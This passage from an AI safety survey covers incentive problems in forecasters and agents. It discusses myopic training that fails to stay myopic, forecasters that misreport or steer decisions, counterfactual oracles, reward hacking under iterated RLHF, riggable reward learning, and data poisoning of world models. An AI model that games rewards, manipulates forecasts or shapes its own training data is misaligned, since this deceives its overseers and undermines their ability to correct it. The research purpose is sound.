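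In another test, an agent could give up 0.5 of reward now to gain 1 at the next step. Its discount factor was 0, so it was supposed to ignore the later gain. With population-based training, agents often pursued the later gain anyway. Q-learning agents trained without a population did so in three of five runs. They usually repeated their last action, so they tended to make the sacrifice just as the reward for the previous one arrived, and training credited that reward to the new sacrifice. MONA relies on myopic training, and these results show that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't always produce myopic behaviour.

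The researchers also built a simple simulation of a news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender made more accurate predictions but also changed users' interests faster and further. They tried moving the models between copies of the environment so that a model rarely benefited from its own influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the two small tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

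### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

A designer could ask for a separate forecast of each possible action's outcome. If the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action is taken, the correct forecast for a given action no longer depends on what the forecaster reports. A decision market works this way. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a prediction market for each action, combined with a rule that uses the forecasts to choose an action.

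Only the chosen action produces a result, so nobody can check the forecasts for the other actions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm's work on decision markets. Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast chance of success.

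| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by misreporting its forecast for A, because B is easier to predict and the false forecast is never tested. An agent that always takes the action with the highest forecast creates the same incentive if its forecaster learns to maximise accuracy on the observed results.

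The standard remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance. If the decision-maker takes action $a$ with probability $\phi_a$, the forecaster receives its usual score divided by $\phi_a$. An action's expected contribution to the total score is then

$$\phi_a\times\frac{S_a}{\phi_a}=S_a,$$

so the forecaster gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. In the example, the honest forecasts have a total expected error of 0.44 and the false ones 0.53, regardless of which action the decision-maker usually takes.

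Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the lower forecast 1% of the time. With honest forecasts, this reduces the average chance of success only from 50% to 49.75%, but the score for that action is multiplied by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and can lead to large losses for whoever pays them. The decision-maker must also be willing to take every action on the list, including dangerous ones. Decoupled approval avoids this requirement because an overseer can rate an action that no one takes, whereas an outcome forecast can be checked only if someone takes the action.

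Boeken and colleagues describe two other remedies. The first rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This again requires measuring outcomes, which creates a reason to tamper with the measurement. The second subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable error from the score. In the earlier table, that would leave only the penalty for misreporting, which is zero at the honest report of 0.4. However, the estimate needs at least two results for each action taken, and the forecaster still isn't penalized for lying about an action that no one takes.

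### Competing forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Making events easier to predict raises all their scores equally, so no forecaster gains from doing it. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster gives action A a 0.2 chance of success and the other honestly gives it 0.5, the decision-maker takes A, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.09 less than the honest one on average.

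Hudson proved that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The forecasts for that action are honest, but those for other actions may not be. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can provide the guarantee.

Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the forecaster became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition kept both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results improving, and it reduced manipulation in forecasters that had already learned it.

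This is direct evidence that a trained forecaster can learn to steer decisions. However, Hudson's training method calculated how each forecast would affect the choice and used the result to improve the forecaster's score, and most forecasters don't learn that way. There appears to be no published test of this effect in a language model that makes forecasts.

### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the forecaster's incentive to influence anyone. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Theirs occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the real result and scores the answer. When there is no erasure, people read the answer, but the oracle's reward is 0. The reward is therefore

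$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads it. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle receives a reward only when it has no readers.

The oracle's answer may not match what happens once people read it. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of success without a forecast, and a chance of $0.2+0.5p$ when people read a forecast of $p$. If the oracle predicts 0.3 and people read it, the chance becomes 0.35. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network correctly predicted what a company would earn without publicity, showing that prediction to the public raised the actual profit by 30%. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions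 but not for public ones.

A mismatch between a forecast and the actual outcome can be useful when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help keep those risks from coming true. An oracle that describes what would happen without its warning gives them a reason to act.

The design has several limits:

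- The automatic system has to be able to check the answer, and the oracle must have no way to manipulate it.
- The oracle learns only from erasures. If they happen 1% of the time, a thousand training examples require about a hundred thousand questions.
- After an erasure, nobody can put the same question to another oracle. If they did, the first oracle might predict the effects of the second one's answer.
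- Someone has to produce the result without seeing the forecast. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes test the treatment after an erasure.

Having to act without the forecast is especially awkward when the forecast is an agent's reward. To train the oracle to judge plans, people would have to carry out some plans without its judgement, including some it might have rejected as dangerous. Gathering the training data might therefore be dangerous, even though the oracle's incentives would be safer. Apart from the small demonstration, the support for this design is theoretical.

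### When the agent supplies the training data

Even a forecaster with no incentive to influence events may learn from data that the agent has influenced. Retraining on the agent's recent behaviour can correct errors that the agent exploits, as it did for the robot world models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this loop by running four rounds of RLHF with small language models. In each round, a larger model standing in for human judges made new comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

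The policies exploited the reward model less in later rounds, but some exploitation remained after four rounds in every version. For most methods, performance improved little after the third round. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample from each round.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that performance eventually collapsed under earlier methods that alternated between updating a reward model and a policy, and that a small change to the policy's updates prevented this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2023 finding that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. A forecaster that learns from one agent's behaviour may therefore be reliable only for agents that behave similarly.

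An agent that cares about later rewards could also influence what the forecaster learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns the child a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother. The paper calls such a learning process "riggable" because the agent's choices change which reward function it can expect to learn. If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know their opinion, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the child can't influence the result.

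Similarly, an agent might avoid trying an overrated plan where its failure would be obvious, so that the forecaster never learns to lower the plan's rating. Myopic training should remove this incentive, but tests by Krueger and colleagues show that some training methods can restore it.

The agent would not need to change much of the data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) shows that limited changes to the data used to fine-tune a world model can alter both its predictions and the plans based on them. In that paper, an outside attacker made the changes. There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent learned to shape its forecaster's training data to earn more reward later.
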